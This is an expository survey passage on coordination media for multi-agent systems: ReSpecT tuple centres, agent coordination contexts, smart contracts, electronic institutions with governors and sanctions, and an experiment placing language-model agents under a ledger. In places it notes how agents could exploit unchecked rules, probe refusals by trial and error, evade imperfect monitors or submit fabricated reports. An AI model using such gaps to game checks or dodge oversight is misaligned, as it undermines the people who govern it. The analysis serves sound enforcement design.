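### How a reaction runs

A ReSpecT rule has the form reaction(E, R), where E describes an event and R lists the steps to carry out when it occurs. The steps resemble Linda's operations, with `in_r` removing a record, `rd_r` reading one and `out_r` writing one. Unlike an agent's `in`, which waits for a match, `in_r` and `rd_r` fail at once if they find none.

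*ReSpecT Overview*, a summary on APICe's website, describes two guarantees. Each reaction happens entirely or not at all, so if one step fails, the tuple centre undoes the steps before it. The tuple centre also runs every reaction that an event triggers, and any that those reactions trigger, before handling the next event. Agents therefore see an operation and all its consequences as a single change.

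A failed reaction does not block the operation that triggered it, so the programmer can reject a record only by writing a reaction that deletes it within the same step, before any other agent can see it. In the notation introduced earlier, every operation is in Adm and the rules are in U.

ReSpecT can express any rule that a computer can evaluate. As a result, faulty reactions may trigger one another forever, and since the next request has to wait for them to finish, one bad rule can block the medium for every agent.

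Unlike a controller, a reaction can read every record in the medium, whichever agent it concerns. The tuple centre also runs on its host's machine, out of the agents' reach. But like any central coordinator, it can become a bottleneck or fail. In *Time-Aware Coordination in ReSpecT*, Omicini, Ricci and Viroli (2005) argue from their own experience that a suitable system design avoids this problem in most applications, but they give no measurements.

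### The dining philosophers

The standard example in the ReSpecT literature is the dining philosophers problem, which Dijkstra published in 1965. Four agents, A to D, sit around a table with four chopsticks, one between each pair of neighbours. They alternate between thinking and eating, and an agent needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. A needs chopsticks 1 and 2, B needs 2 and 3, C needs 3 and 4, and D needs 4 and 1. The chopsticks stand for any resources that agents need in combination, such as two files that have to change together.

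In plain Linda, each chopstick is a record such as chop(1), and an agent picks up its two chopsticks with two separate `in` operations. If A takes chopstick 1, B takes 2, C takes 3 and D takes 4, each then waits forever for a chopstick that a neighbour is holding, which is a deadlock. Omicini's 2009–2010 lecture course *Tuple-based Coordination* gives a more careful protocol in which an agent puts its first chopstick back if the second is not free. This can avoid the deadlock but leaves part of the coordination to the agents.

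With a tuple centre, agent A makes a single request, in(chops(1,2)), eats, and returns the pair with out(chops(1,2)). Inside the tuple centre, the chopsticks remain separate records. Seven reactions convert between the two forms:

1. When an agent requests a pair, write a record of the request, such as required(1,2).
2. When such a record appears, remove the two single chopsticks and write the pair.
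3. When the agent has received its pair, delete the record of the request.
4. When an agent returns a pair, write the two single chopsticks.
5. When an agent returns a pair, also delete the pair itself.
6. When a single chopstick appears and a waiting request needs it as its first chopstick, remove both chopsticks for that request and write the pair.
7. Do the same if a waiting request needs it as its second chopstick.

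In ReSpecT, reaction 2 looks like this:

`reaction(out_r(required(X,Y)), (in_r(chop(X)), in_r(chop(Y)), out_r(chops(X,Y)))).`

If chopstick X is on the table but Y is not, the second step fails and the tuple centre puts X back. The agent's request stays open because its `in` has not yet found a pair to remove.

| Step | Event | Result | Single chopsticks on the table | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
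| 0 | Start | – | 1, 2, 3, 4 | – |
| 1 | A requests (1,2) | A gets its pair | 3, 4 | – |
| 2 | B requests (2,3) | Reaction 2 fails, as 2 is missing | 3, 4 | B |
| 3 | C requests (3,4) | C gets its pair | none | B |
| 4 | A returns (1,2) | Reaction 6 fails for B, as 3 is missing | 1, 2 | B |
| 5 | C returns (3,4) | Reaction 7 makes B's pair, and B gets it | 1, 4 | – |

At step 2, B waits without holding chopstick 3, so C can still eat. Waiting without holding anything also prevents deadlock. After every step, each chopstick is either on the table or in a complete pair held by an agent. A deadlock needs a circle of agents who each hold something and wait for more, but an agent waiting for its pair holds nothing, so no such circle can form, whatever order the agents act in.

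The argument depends on each agent returning one pair before it requests another, which the seven reactions do not check. If A takes (1,2), C takes (3,4), and each then requests the other's pair, both wait forever. The reactions also do not check that an agent received the pair it returns. While A is eating, D can write chops(1,2), which reaction 4 turns into two extra chopsticks, and B can then eat next to A. The job board had the same weakness, since any agent could write a second token.

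Even well-behaved agents can leave a neighbour hungry, because the reactions do not maintain a queue. Suppose A is waiting while B and D eat. D returns its pair and takes it again before B has finished, and B then does the same before D has finished. If this continues, chopsticks 1 and 2 are never on the table together, so A never eats.

### An agent that never returns its pair

If A takes its pair and keeps it, perhaps because A has crashed, B and D can never eat again. None of the seven reactions can help, because they respond to actions and A is not performing any.

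Omicini and colleagues therefore give each tuple centre a clock and let reactions respond to the time. They add one reaction to the table and change another:

- When an agent receives its pair at time T, the new reaction writes a record such as used(1,2,T). It also reads the maximum eating time from another record and sets an alarm for the moment when that time runs out.
- If the alarm goes off and the used record is still there, the tuple centre deletes it and writes two new single chopsticks.
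- When an agent returns a pair, the new version of reaction 4 writes the single chopsticks only if it can first remove a matching used record.

Suppose the limit is 60 seconds and A takes its pair at second 100. At second 160, the tuple centre creates new chopsticks 1 and 2, and B gets its pair at once if it is waiting and chopstick 3 is free. If A returns its old pair at second 200, reaction 4 fails and reaction 5 deletes the pair, so no chopstick exists twice. If A had returned the pair on time, the alarm would have had no effect because there would have been no used record. The alarm also could not cut short a later meal, because that meal's record would contain a different time.

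None of this makes A stop eating. Ricci and Viroli emphasise in *Timed Coordination Artifacts with ReSpecT* (2004), which describes an earlier version of the same extension, that the tuple centre never interrupts an agent and that its rules concern only the interaction. A can therefore still be eating at second 165, when B starts. The time limit keeps B from starving, but it removes the guarantee that neighbours never eat at the same time. If chopstick 2 stands for the right to change a file, A and B may now both change the file. A gets no warning, because its `out` at second 200 appears to succeed.

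The maximum eating time is an ordinary record, so an operator can change it while the system is running. But any agent can change it too, unless something restricts access. Removing the record does more damage than raising the limit, because the new reaction then fails whenever an agent takes a pair, and the tuple centre writes no used record. When the agent returns the pair, reaction 4 also fails and reaction 5 deletes the pair, so those two chopsticks are permanently lost.

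Ricci and Viroli's paper also covers the contract net protocol, in which an agent owes work and not just the return of a record. A master agent announces a task, workers bid for it, and the winner confirms and carries it out. The tuple centre's reactions set a deadline for each stage. If the winner does not deliver the result in time, the tuple centre marks the contract as aborted and records the late agent's name and the time since the task began. Other agents have to decide how to respond.

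### An agent that eats without asking

Suppose instead that D ignores the chopsticks and eats with its fingers. D performs no operation on the tuple centre, so no event occurs and no reaction can run, however well it is designed. Omicini states the general limit that a medium cannot order its participants to do anything if they are agents.

The table's designer can fix this only by making eating itself pass through the medium. Suppose the tuple centre also controls the food, and an agent has to request every portion from it. A reaction can then provide a portion only if a used record shows that the agent currently has a valid pair. The record would have to name the agent, which is possible because reactions can see who performed an operation. D then gets no food without chopsticks. The same check ends A's overdue meal, because A's record disappears when the alarm goes off and A gets no more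 portions.

Later versions of ReSpecT can connect a tuple centre to physical equipment. In an example from Omicini's course, agents control the temperature of a room by writing requests to a tuple centre, and a reaction sends the corresponding signal to the heater. A programmer could add a reaction that ignores requests above some limit. The limit would hold as long as nobody could operate the heater in any other way.

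### Agent coordination contexts

Several of the gaps above exist because every agent can perform every operation. TuCSoN's `set_spec` operation replaces a tuple centre's reactions, so an agent with access to it could rewrite the rules.

TuCSoN's remedy is the agent coordination context, a private interface that the infrastructure creates for an agent when it enters the system. According to Viroli, Ricci and Omicini (2005), all of the agent's later actions go through this interface, which blocks any that are incorrect for the agent's role. In Omicini's account, the agent first negotiates with the infrastructure over which roles it will take on, and then works through the context it receives. The context defines which operations are available and what policy applies to them. It also tracks any exchange in progress, so the policy can depend on what the agent has already done.

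For example, the policy for A's role could allow only in(chops(1,2)) and out(chops(1,2)), alternating and starting with the request. A could then no longer invent a pair, request a second one while holding the first, remove the record with the time limit, or replace the reactions. If the other three agents have matching policies, the proof that deadlock cannot occur no longer depends on the agents' good behaviour, as long as the alarm deals with pairs that are never returned.

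Like a controller, a context stands between one agent and all the others, applying rules about that agent. The tuple centre adds rules that depend on all the agents together. In the earlier notation, contexts remove operations from Adm, and reactions shape U.

A context still cannot make A return its pair or stop D from eating with its fingers. It also relies on the infrastructure to tell agents apart. Omicini lists agent identity among the minimum requirements. An owner who can register two agents under different names may get two seats at the table.

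### Operating instructions

The policy limits A to two operations, but A still has to know to request its pair, eat, and return the pair within the limit. These steps are the table's operating instructions, as Ricci and Viroli use the term in *Coordination Artifacts*, where using an artifact simply means following its instructions step by step. The instructions can be short because the artifact does the difficult part, and they can differ by role.

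Ricci and Viroli acknowledge that tuple centres do not directly support operating instructions. These are only implicit in the reactions, so an agent would have to read the reactions to work out how to behave. A specified agent seldom needs to do this, because its programmer has read the documentation and coded the right sequence of operations. A language model could read the reactions when it arrives, but this does not ensure that it complies. It could also notice that the reactions never check whether a returned pair is genuine.

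### Smart contracts as programmable media

Programmable media of this kind are now widely used on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers, and a smart contract is a program on that ledger with its own stored data. Agents can change the data only by sending transactions, which run the contract's code. In *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, Paredes García (2026) argues that smart contracts are coordination artifacts. Trading programs and similar agents watch the ledger and act when it changes, often without exchanging messages.

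Like a tuple centre, the ledger processes one transaction at a time, and a failed transaction leaves the contract's data unchanged. Every computer in the network runs the rules, so no single host could tamper with them, whereas a tuple centre's host could. However, each transaction incurs a fee, even if it fails.

Paredes García's main example is a board where each task is OPEN, CLAIMED, DONE or EXPIRED. The contract accepts a claim only if the task is still OPEN, so no task has two claimants, as in the earlier proof about job claims. But agents can still race wastefully for a task. If five agents submit claims for the same open task, the contract accepts the first claim it processes and rejects the other four, even though their owners paid to submit them.

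The race can also be unfair. Transactions are usually visible to others before the ledger processes them, so a rival can see a claim and pay a higher fee to get ahead of it. A contract can make this harder by requiring two rounds. Each agent first submits a hash of its intended action combined with a random value, so rivals cannot read the action and copy it. The agent reveals the action only after a delay. This roughly doubles the cost and adds a wait of at least one block (the batch in which a ledger processes transactions). An agent can also submit a hash and never reveal the action, so Paredes García suggests taking a deposit that such an agent loses.

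He recommends a similar deposit for agents that claim a task and never finish it. When the time limit passes, the claim lapses and the task becomes available again, which is regimentation. The claimant also loses the deposit, which is a sanction.

Time limits are harder to handle here than in ReSpecT, because a contract runs only when somebody sends it a transaction and so cannot act on its own when a deadline passes. It can check the deadline when the next claim arrives, but Paredes García points out that an expired task can stay marked OPEN indefinitely if nobody pays to update it, and agents will keep wasting effort on it.

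For the same reason, any action a contract requires depends on an agent that wants to carry it out. On the lending service Aave, each loan has a "health factor", which falls as the borrower's collateral loses value relative to the debt. Once it drops below 1.0, the contract allows any agent to trigger a forced sale of the collateral and collect a bonus. No agent has a duty to start the sale, however, and perhaps none will if the bonus does not cover the costs.

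Paredes García also compares the task board with two alternatives, one in which agents negotiate claims through private messages and one in which a central scheduler assigns the tasks. He expects the scheduler to waste the least effort when everyone behaves well, and the board to be the most transparent and require the least trust. He bases these expectations on reasoning about the mechanisms, without simulation or measurement. He adds that a fair test of the systems under attack would have to give all three the same deposits and time limits, since otherwise any advantage might come from those and not from the ledger.

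The contract does not affect how agents respond to what they read. Paredes García's model leaves open how each agent decides whether to act, so an agent could use a simple threshold or a learned policy. Leaving a CLAIMED task alone is therefore still a convention, as it was on the job board.

Agents also have to decide which entries to believe. Contracts can announce new tasks in an event log, and a malicious contract can publish false announcements to lure agents into paying for useless transactions. Careful agents check which contract made an announcement and compare the announcement with that contract's stored data, but the ledger doesn't require these checks.

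Contracts are vulnerable to similar false inputs when they depend on facts from outside the ledger. A lending contract, for example, needs the current price of the collateral, which it gets from an external source called an oracle. If someone corrupts the oracle, the contract receives a false price in a valid format and allows forced sales that should not take place. The usual defences are to average prices over time or to take the median of several oracles. An attacker then has to distort the price for longer or corrupt more oracles, but the contract still cannot check the price itself.

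## Electronic institutions: an auction with a governor for every agent

Many activities that agents share follow a procedure. An auction, for example, accepts bids only while a round is open, and the winner has to pay afterwards. A medium that enforces such rules must track each activity's stage, its participants and their roles. Electronic institutions are media built for this purpose. They imitate human institutions, and the usual example is the Spanish fish market. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) describes how sellers there deliver their fish, buyers register and bid in an auction, and the winners then pay.

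In *AMELI* (2004), Esteva, Rosell and colleagues presented software that runs such institutions. A designer draws the rules in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, which saves them as a file. AMELI loads the file and applies its rules to whichever agents join. The designer can change the rules by loading a new file, without reprogramming AMELI. The agents may have different owners and may be selfish or even fraudulent. The only technical requirement is that they can open a communication channel.

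### Roles, scenes and the links between them

Esteva and colleagues' example is a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers name prices. It has two main scenes, which are group conversations with a fixed protocol. In the meeting room, traders tell a trade manager what they want to buy or sell. When enough of them are interested in the same commodity, the manager opens a trade room for it. There is only one meeting room, but many trade rooms can be open at once.

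A scene's protocol is a directed graph whose nodes are states of the conversation and whose arcs are transitions between them. Each arc has either a time-out or a message pattern, such as "a buyer demands some quantity at some price". A message is valid if it matches the pattern on an arc leaving the current state and satisfies any constraints on that arc. These constraints can depend on what agents have already said. For example, once all bids and offers are in, a constraint can allow buyers to accept only the lowest offer.

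The patterns refer to roles, so the same protocol works for any set of traders. Each scene also sets a minimum and maximum number of agents per role, and the states in which agents in each role may enter or leave.

Agents move between scenes through links called transitions, which are open only to certain roles. Some transitions let an agent choose where to go next, and others make agents wait for one another before they move on. In the double auction, a trader takes on the role of buyer or seller as it moves from the meeting room to a trade room.

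### The path of one message

AMELI itself consists of four kinds of internal agent:

| Internal agent | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Institution manager | One per institution | Admits agents and starts new scenes |
| Transition manager | One per transition | Checks and carries out moves between scenes |
| Scene manager | One per running scene | Applies the scene's protocol |
| Governor | One per participating agent | Connects its agent to the institution and tracks the agent's obligations |

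A trader can communicate only with its own governor, so the other three kinds are out of its reach. Suppose a buyer in a trade room wants to demand 10 units at 18 euros each:

1. The buyer sends the demand to its governor, which forwards it to the scene manager.
2. The scene manager checks whether the demand matches an arc from the current state and satisfies the constraints on that arc.
3. If it does, the scene manager moves the scene to its next state and records the values 10 and 18, since later constraints may depend on them.
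4. The scene manager sends the demand to the governors of the agents it is meant for, and they deliver it.
5. The buyer's governor reports that the action succeeded.

Esteva and colleagues show a run in which the second step failed. A buyer called BIGWire tried to demand 0 units at 18 euros, which violated a constraint. The scene manager rejected the message, so it had no effect on the auction, and BIGWire's governor reported the failure. This is regimentation, and like the budget law, it works the same way for specified and learned agents.

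BIGWire learns that its action failed, unlike a client whose query the budget law drops, and AMELI's failure messages also give the reason. This feedback helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but it also helps an agent that wants to get around a rule find out by trial and error what the rule allows.

A scene manager can apply rules that involve several traders because it has a record of everything said in its scene, but this requires every message in the scene to pass through it. Each scene has its own manager, and the managers can run on separate machines. Esteva and colleagues report no speed measurements.

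### An obligation to pay

The scene manager can reject a demand for 0 units, but it has nothing to reject when a buyer fails to pay. AMELI therefore treats obligations differently and only records them. The buyer's governor does this with two rules for each norm. In simplified notation, the norm "whoever accepts an offer must pay" becomes:

- R1: accepted(offer) → add the obligation to pay, and add rule R2′
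- R2′: paid(price) → delete the obligation, and delete rule R2′

R2′ contains the names and the price from the particular sale. If the buyer accepts an offer of 10 units at 18 euros, R1 records an obligation to pay the seller 180 euros, and R2′ applies only to a message with exactly that content. When the message arrives, the obligation and R2′ disappear. The governor tells the buyer about each change, and the buyer can ask for a list of its obligations at any time.

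AMELI stores pending obligations as a set, which cannot contain the same item twice. If the buyer makes two identical purchases from the same seller, the two debts therefore count as one, and a single payment clears both. A designer can prevent this by including an order number in the payment message.

R2′ also responds to a message rather than to the payment itself. d'Inverno and colleagues point out that an institution has to connect its terms to things in the real world. In their fish market, the auctioneer's declaration that a box is sold triggers the transfer from the buyer's bank account. Without such a connection, a buyer could clear its debt by sending a correctly formed but false message, "paid 180 euros".

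If the buyer sends no payment message, the obligation stays on the list. The two rules include no deadline or penalty. In Schneider's terms, "the buyer eventually pays" is a liveness property, so there is never a moment at which the buyer has definitely violated it. The institution's designer has to set a deadline before the institution can punish late payment.

One way to do this is to give the payment scene a time-out that leads to a state where the sale is cancelled. The institution can also bar the buyer from further auctions. A third option is to collect the payment without relying on the buyer to act. In an example from d'Inverno and colleagues, the institution deducts the winning bid from a credit balance that the buyer holds with it. Like the controller that takes back unused budget, the institution can do this only because the balance is its own record.

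### Obligations, permissions and prohibitions in a tuple space

In *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues extend electronic institutions with a fuller record of norms. They call an agent's current obligations, permissions and prohibitions its "normative position", and store these in a Linda tuple space. Only administrative agents can access the space, namely the governors and an "institutional agent" that updates the records. Linda's lack of access permissions therefore does no harm as long as the administrative agents work correctly.

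In their example, agent 4 offers a car for 1,200 and agent 3 accepts. García-Camino and colleagues give the rule for this case in an earlier version of the paper. If a seller offers an item and a buyer later accepts, the buyer must pay the price at some time after accepting. The rule sets no deadline for this obligation either. Another record in the tuple space prohibits agent 3 from asking to leave the payment scene.

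The tuple space distinguishes attempts from utterances. An agent may attempt to send any message, but the attempt becomes an utterance, with an effect on the institution, only if a rule converts it. Two of the sample rules are:

- If an attempt is permitted and not prohibited, it becomes an utterance.
- If an attempt is prohibited, the institutional agent deletes it and reduces the sender's credit by 10%.

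Agent 3 has a credit of 3,000. If it asks to leave without paying, it loses 300, and if it asks again, it loses another 270. Neither request has any other effect, so this design both blocks the violation and punishes the attempt.

Suppose the first rule instead says only "if an attempt is permitted", and buyers in general have permission to leave. Agent 3's request then satisfies both rules, so agent 3 can leave but pays the fine. Sanctioning alone now enforces the prohibition. García-Camino and colleagues warn designers to consider the combined effect of all their rules. They also give rules that let the designer decide whether the obligation or the prohibition prevails when a message is both obligatory and prohibited.

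Their system can also respond when an agent fails to send a required message. The agent's governor can wait for a set time and then record the failure. In practice, this gives the obligation a deadline, and another rule can impose a penalty when the failure is recorded.

The paper also describes a stricter, "draconian" governor. It removes all prohibited messages from the list of options before its agent chooses one. If any of the remaining messages are obligatory, it offers only those. When agent 3's payment is due, the only option offered is therefore to pay, though agent 3 can still refuse to choose anything. The 10% fine never applies under this design, because agents cannot attempt a prohibited message.

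In the published program, a governor marks itself as busy before it consults its agent, and the institutional agent updates the records only when no governor is busy. An agent that never answers would therefore stop all updates for every agent, including any fines, unless its governor gives up after a set time.

### Governing actions other than speech

AMELI checks only messages and moves between scenes. Schumacher and Ossowski, in *The Governing Environment* (2006), criticise this limit and argue that providing a governor for every agent requires heavy computation. They propose that the environment should apply the rules by reacting to events, as a tuple centre does. Besides messages, these events include the arrival or removal of an agent, access to a file or service, movement from one place to another, and the passing of time.

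For example, the environment could send newcomers elsewhere when a space is full, or withdraw an agent's access to a service when its time is up. Schumacher and Ossowski classify such laws and give examples, but they do not measure the burden of governors or test whether their alternative reduces it.

The proposal requires complete mediation, which a trading platform can achieve for its own files, accounts and services, but not for a car in the seller's garage.

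### The objection that traders cannot be regimented

In *Regulated MAS* (2013), Noriega, Chopra and colleagues start with ordinary commerce, where nobody can physically prevent a seller from keeping the money and shipping nothing, or a buyer from refusing to pay. They write that "regimentation is out of the question" for such parties. Buyers and sellers rely instead on contracts, marketplace rules and third parties that step in when somebody breaks them. Using software agents changes little, because the agents represent people or companies, who remain responsible.

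This view is close to research on commitments, to which the chapter's co-authors Chopra and Singh have contributed. A commitment is an obligation one party owes another, and the parties create, transfer and discharge it by sending messages. An observer can therefore judge compliance from the messages, without access to the agents' code. If a party breaks one norm, a second may require compensation, and a third may apply if the party breaks the second. When no further norm applies, the dispute must go to someone outside the system.

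d'Inverno and colleagues list three arguments that researchers give for norms that agents can break. One is that legal systems work this way, and software may have to take over some of their functions. Another is that breaking a norm sometimes serves the common goal better than following it. The third is that autonomy is pointless if an agent cannot disobey. This last argument has little force for many of an auction's rules, since a buyer who cannot demand 0 units is still free to make every real decision. The second is more serious, because a designer cannot foresee every case in which a rule should give way.

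Noriega and colleagues themselves limit the objection by distinguishing what is inside the computer system from what is outside. A bank can prevent an account from being overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. In a personal comment in the same chapter, Noriega, whose 1997 thesis on fish-market auctions helped give rise to electronic institutions, calls regimentation unavoidable for some things, such as the shared vocabulary and the basic actions, but wants most systems to have breakable rules as well.

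The chapter describes a prototype that combines the two, a platform where companies look for partners for environmental projects. The platform fixes the procedures for making and contesting an agreement. Companies can still break the contracts they sign, in which case the platform offers human mediators and automated dispute resolution.

Applied to an auction, the distinction leads to different treatment for different norms:

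| Norm | Where compliance takes place | What the institution can do |
|---|---|---|
| No demands for 0 units | In a message | Reject the message |
| The buyer pays from a deposit | In the institution's accounts | Transfer the money itself |
| The buyer pays from an outside account | At a bank | Set a deadline, then fine or exclude the buyer |
| The seller ships the goods | In the physical world | Collect evidence, then impose a sanction |
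| The seller does not sell the same goods elsewhere | On other markets | Impose a sanction if somebody finds out |

A designer can sometimes change the rules so that the system itself can enforce a norm. If every buyer has to pay a deposit before bidding, the institution no longer has to pursue buyers who don't pay. However, this excludes honest buyers who cannot pay in advance, and it does not make the seller ship the goods.

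The institution also has no power over traders who stay away. d'Inverno and colleagues say that their model suits participants willing and able to follow the institution's rules, and does not apply to systems whose members will not accept any rules.

### Monitors that cannot observe every violation

Sanctioning requires someone to detect the violation. Noriega and colleagues note that detection is usually easier for obligations than for prohibitions. A buyer who has paid has reason to prove it, but a seller who has broken a prohibition has no reason to report it, so the monitor has to watch everywhere the violation could happen. According to d'Inverno and colleagues, if the institution can observe every violation, it can ensure that a consequence always follows. Otherwise, it needs enforcers who look for violations, and possibly a procedure for deciding who is to blame.

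Such a monitor can catch every violation without false accusations only if no violation looks exactly like compliance. Suppose a seller must not sell the same car on another market, and the monitor observes only its own market. The seller could comply or secretly sell the car elsewhere, and the monitor's observations could be identical in both cases. Because its verdict can depend only on those observations, it must either accuse the seller in both cases, including the one where the seller is innocent, or accuse in neither and miss the violation. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does deciding at random, because the probability of an accusation is then the same in both cases.

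This also limits what fines can achieve. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe a model by Fagundes and colleagues in which agents weigh the cost of a sanction by the probability that the monitor detects the violation. A simple version uses four quantities:

- g is what an agent gains by violating the norm;
- F is the fine;
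- p is the probability that a violator has to pay the fine;
- q is the probability that a compliant agent has to pay it by mistake.

On average, violating the norm yields g − pF, and complying yields −qF. Violation therefore pays if g is greater than (p − q)F.

Suppose the gain is 100, the fine is 300, and the monitor never accuses anyone falsely. If it detects half of all violations, the expected fine is 150, which is more than the gain, so violations are deterred. If it detects only a quarter, the expected fine is 75, and the institution would have to raise the fine above 400 to deter violations. If a violation looks exactly like compliance, the monitor accuses violators and compliant agents at the same rate (p equals q), and no fine can deter violations.

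The calculation assumes that agents care about their average balance and estimate the probabilities correctly. A specified agent may have such a calculation in its code. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models respond to penalties in this way.

An institution can enforce the norm better by observing more, for example by sharing records with other markets. It can also replace the norm with one it can check, such as a rule that sellers must deposit the car's ownership papers before they offer it. Like FORGE's rules about information flow, the replacement is stricter than the original, and it burdens sellers who would have complied anyway.

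### Sanctions in norm languages

AMELI's two rules for an obligation do not provide for sanctions. Yan and colleagues review how several languages for writing norms represent them. Some express a sanction as another obligation, such as an official's obligation to collect a fine. Another makes the sanction a fixed part of the norm.

Yan and colleagues' language, NPL(s), has separate rules for sanctions. An obligation in this language specifies the agent, the goal it must achieve, a deadline, and a condition that must remain true for the obligation to stay in force. The obligation ends as fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive, and each outcome can trigger sanction rules, which have their own conditions. Several norms can use the same sanction rule, and a sanction may also be a reward for compliance.

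In their example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule creates a fine of 20. The rule can therefore allow exceptions that regimentation would rule out. A second norm gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to apply the fine, which a factor of 10 raises to 200. If Bob doesn't, another sanction rule orders his removal from the system.

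The program that interprets NPL(s) only works out which sanctions are due. Something else has to carry them out, and in Alice's case this is Bob, who may fail to do so. Further norms could call for punishing an agent that fails to punish Bob, and so on, but the chain has to end somewhere. Yan and colleagues end it by assuming that the environment itself can remove Bob. This step does not depend on any agent's cooperation, because the medium controls which agents can access it.

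Yan and colleagues also programmed a case study based on a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and other liquids. One agent controls each filling station, and another estimates how fast the liquid flows through the valve. If bottles contain too much or too little, the station's agent can order the valve's agent to correct its estimate or, after three violations in a row, to start a cleaning procedure. After five in a row, the agent in charge of the plant can stop sending orders to the station or call for a repair. The agents in this design carry out the sanctions obediently. Yan and colleagues leave tests in the real plant to future work.

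Most of these sanctions are repairs, such as changing a setting or cleaning a valve, so they work even on an agent with nothing at stake. An auction house cannot adjust a trader's program, but it can stop doing business with the trader, just as the plant stops using a faulty station.

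## A simulated settlement: the same rules with different minds

Electronic institutions are meant to apply their rules in the same way to every trader, whatever program the trader runs. Researchers have mostly argued for this from the design of the software, and have sometimes proved it formally. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested a claim of this kind by experiment. They built a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow and changed its inhabitants while keeping its rules fixed. In one experiment, they replaced all the inhabitants with a language model.

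The closest precedent they found is a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in a double auction with programs that bid at random, and the market remained largely efficient.

### Mind, institution and world

Copperhollow has three parts, which Marsden and colleagues separated before they designed any of the experiments:

- The mind is the part of each inhabitant that observes, remembers and chooses what to attempt.
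- The institution is an append-only ledger, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. It accepts or refuses every act that an inhabitant attempts.
- The world is the physical state of the settlement, such as its water, ore and mine supports. It follows fixed laws, without random events.

The ledger checks each act against the state of the world, regardless of who attempts it or what they believe. If an inhabitant tries to haul a load of ore that has already arrived, the ledger rejects the act and returns a machine-readable reason. In Paredes García's terms, the minds are the responses Rᵢ, and the ledger applies Adm and U.

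In the experiments on minds, five inhabitants have standing duties, such as drawing water and hauling ore, and a run lasts a simulated week. Marsden and colleagues fixed five properties in advance:

1. There is a single accepted history, which never splits and which no inhabitant can redefine privately.
2. The ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a machine-readable reason.
3. The ledger alone is enough to reconstruct an inhabitant's duties, even if the inhabitant has lost its memory.
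4. The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
5. The ledger never accepts a claim of a completed duty that the world's own record contradicts.

### Four changes to the inhabitants

The original inhabitants are specified agents with deterministic programs. Each stores its beliefs along with their sources. Two gaps in the program turned out to matter. An agent ignores the source and strength of the underlying belief when it chooses an action, and no part of the program responds to a refusal.

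Marsden and colleagues ran each combination of conditions three times. They treat these runs as controlled cases, not as a sample, and report no significance tests.

They began by removing parts of the minds. Removing the gate that controls which observations become lasting beliefs did the most damage. Without it, the average number of stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run. All five properties held, but no inhabitant attempted an invalid act in any of the 21 runs in this series, so these runs did not test whether the ledger refuses such acts.

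Next, they shut down the minds mid-task and restarted them ten simulated minutes later without their private state. The restarted minds learned their duties from the ledger and completed an accepted act within another ten minutes, and the ledger accepted no work twice.

Other runs in the same series showed that a programmed mind can behave very badly even under sound rules. While "asleep", the minds generated guesses about the world, and in each run one mind acted on a false guess about a load of ore. It tried to haul the load more than 800 times in a week, and the ledger rejected every attempt.

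The third change was to replace the programmed minds with a panel of five language-model agents, all using deepseek-v4-flash. The panel made 321 to 429 accepted acts in each quiet run, compared with 16 to 18 for the programmed minds. Over twelve runs, it made 2,581 claims of completed duties, and none were false. In three of these runs, Marsden and colleagues shut the panel down midway and restarted it. The panel had no stored memory, so the restarted agents had only the information the institution provided, but the ledger still accepted no work twice.

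The panel also handled one kind of conflict much better. When another inhabitant held a temporary exclusive claim on a resource, the programmed minds tried to use it anyway about 41 times per run. The panel tried once in each of two runs and three times in the third, then stopped. Marsden and colleagues had predicted that this case would be the most dangerous to their design. They caution that the panel may have stopped because it was slower, not because it understood the refusal. The programmed minds' persistence is also a fault of this program, since a programmer could add a rule to stop after a refusal.

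Finally, they gave the programmed minds false testimony. An outside source told all five minds about a load of ore that had never existed, and the runs differed in how far the minds trusted the source:

| Treatment of the source | Futile acts in each of three runs |
|---|---|
| Trusted | 961, 837, 877 |
| Trust check bypassed | 884, 992, 897 |
| Distrusted | 0, 0, 0 |

In the six runs where the minds believed the falsehood, the inhabitants therefore wasted 5,455 acts on it, or about 900 per run. The ledger refused them all, which kept the falsehood out of the accepted history, but the inhabitants avoided the wasted effort only when they distrusted it. On a medium with limited capacity, such as the database in the budget example, thousands of refused requests could also slow down everyone else.

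### Changing an evidence rule instead

Marsden and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the minds the same and changing the institution. Saboteurs cut mine supports at night, the mine collapses days later, and a tribunal with a fixed procedure decides what happened. An examiner can find tool marks but looks closely only if the danger came as a surprise. The rule under test requires each warning to record the reading it replaced, so the tribunal can tell a sudden alarm from an old one.

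Adding this rule reduced false attributions, in which the tribunal blames an innocent inhabitant, from 44 to 4 of 107 verdicts. Correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75, and 28 cases remained unexplained with or without the rule. In a related experiment, Marsden and colleagues removed the recorded information from a growing share of warnings. False attributions rose about tenfold, but the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before and was just as decisive, so an operator watching only those figures would have missed the problem.

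### What the settlement did and did not test

The most obvious objection is that the five properties hold by construction, because the ledger's purpose is to enforce them. Marsden and colleagues reply that databases are also designed to be consistent, yet experiments are still needed to find out whether they stay consistent under load. The reply is fair, but it narrows the result. The earlier proof about job claims already covers every possible response, so changing the agents can't add to it. Changing them can reveal faults in the software meant to implement such a design, but only in situations that actually come up.

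For this reason, Marsden and colleagues separate properties that the runs load-tested from properties that held without being tested. They count the first four as load-tested. The fifth was not, because the panel never made a false claim of completion for the ledger to refuse. The 2,581 true claims are evidence about the panel's accuracy in this setting, not about the ledger's check. A scripted inhabitant that submitted false claims would have tested the check directly.

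Nearly all of the 5,455 refusals concern the same nonexistent load of ore, so they mostly test one check repeatedly.

A simulation also makes enforcement easier in two ways. Inhabitants can affect the world only through acts that the ledger evaluates, so mediation is complete. The ledger can also check a claim of completed work against the true state of the world, because the world is part of the same software. The job board's repository had no such record that could expose a fabricated test report.

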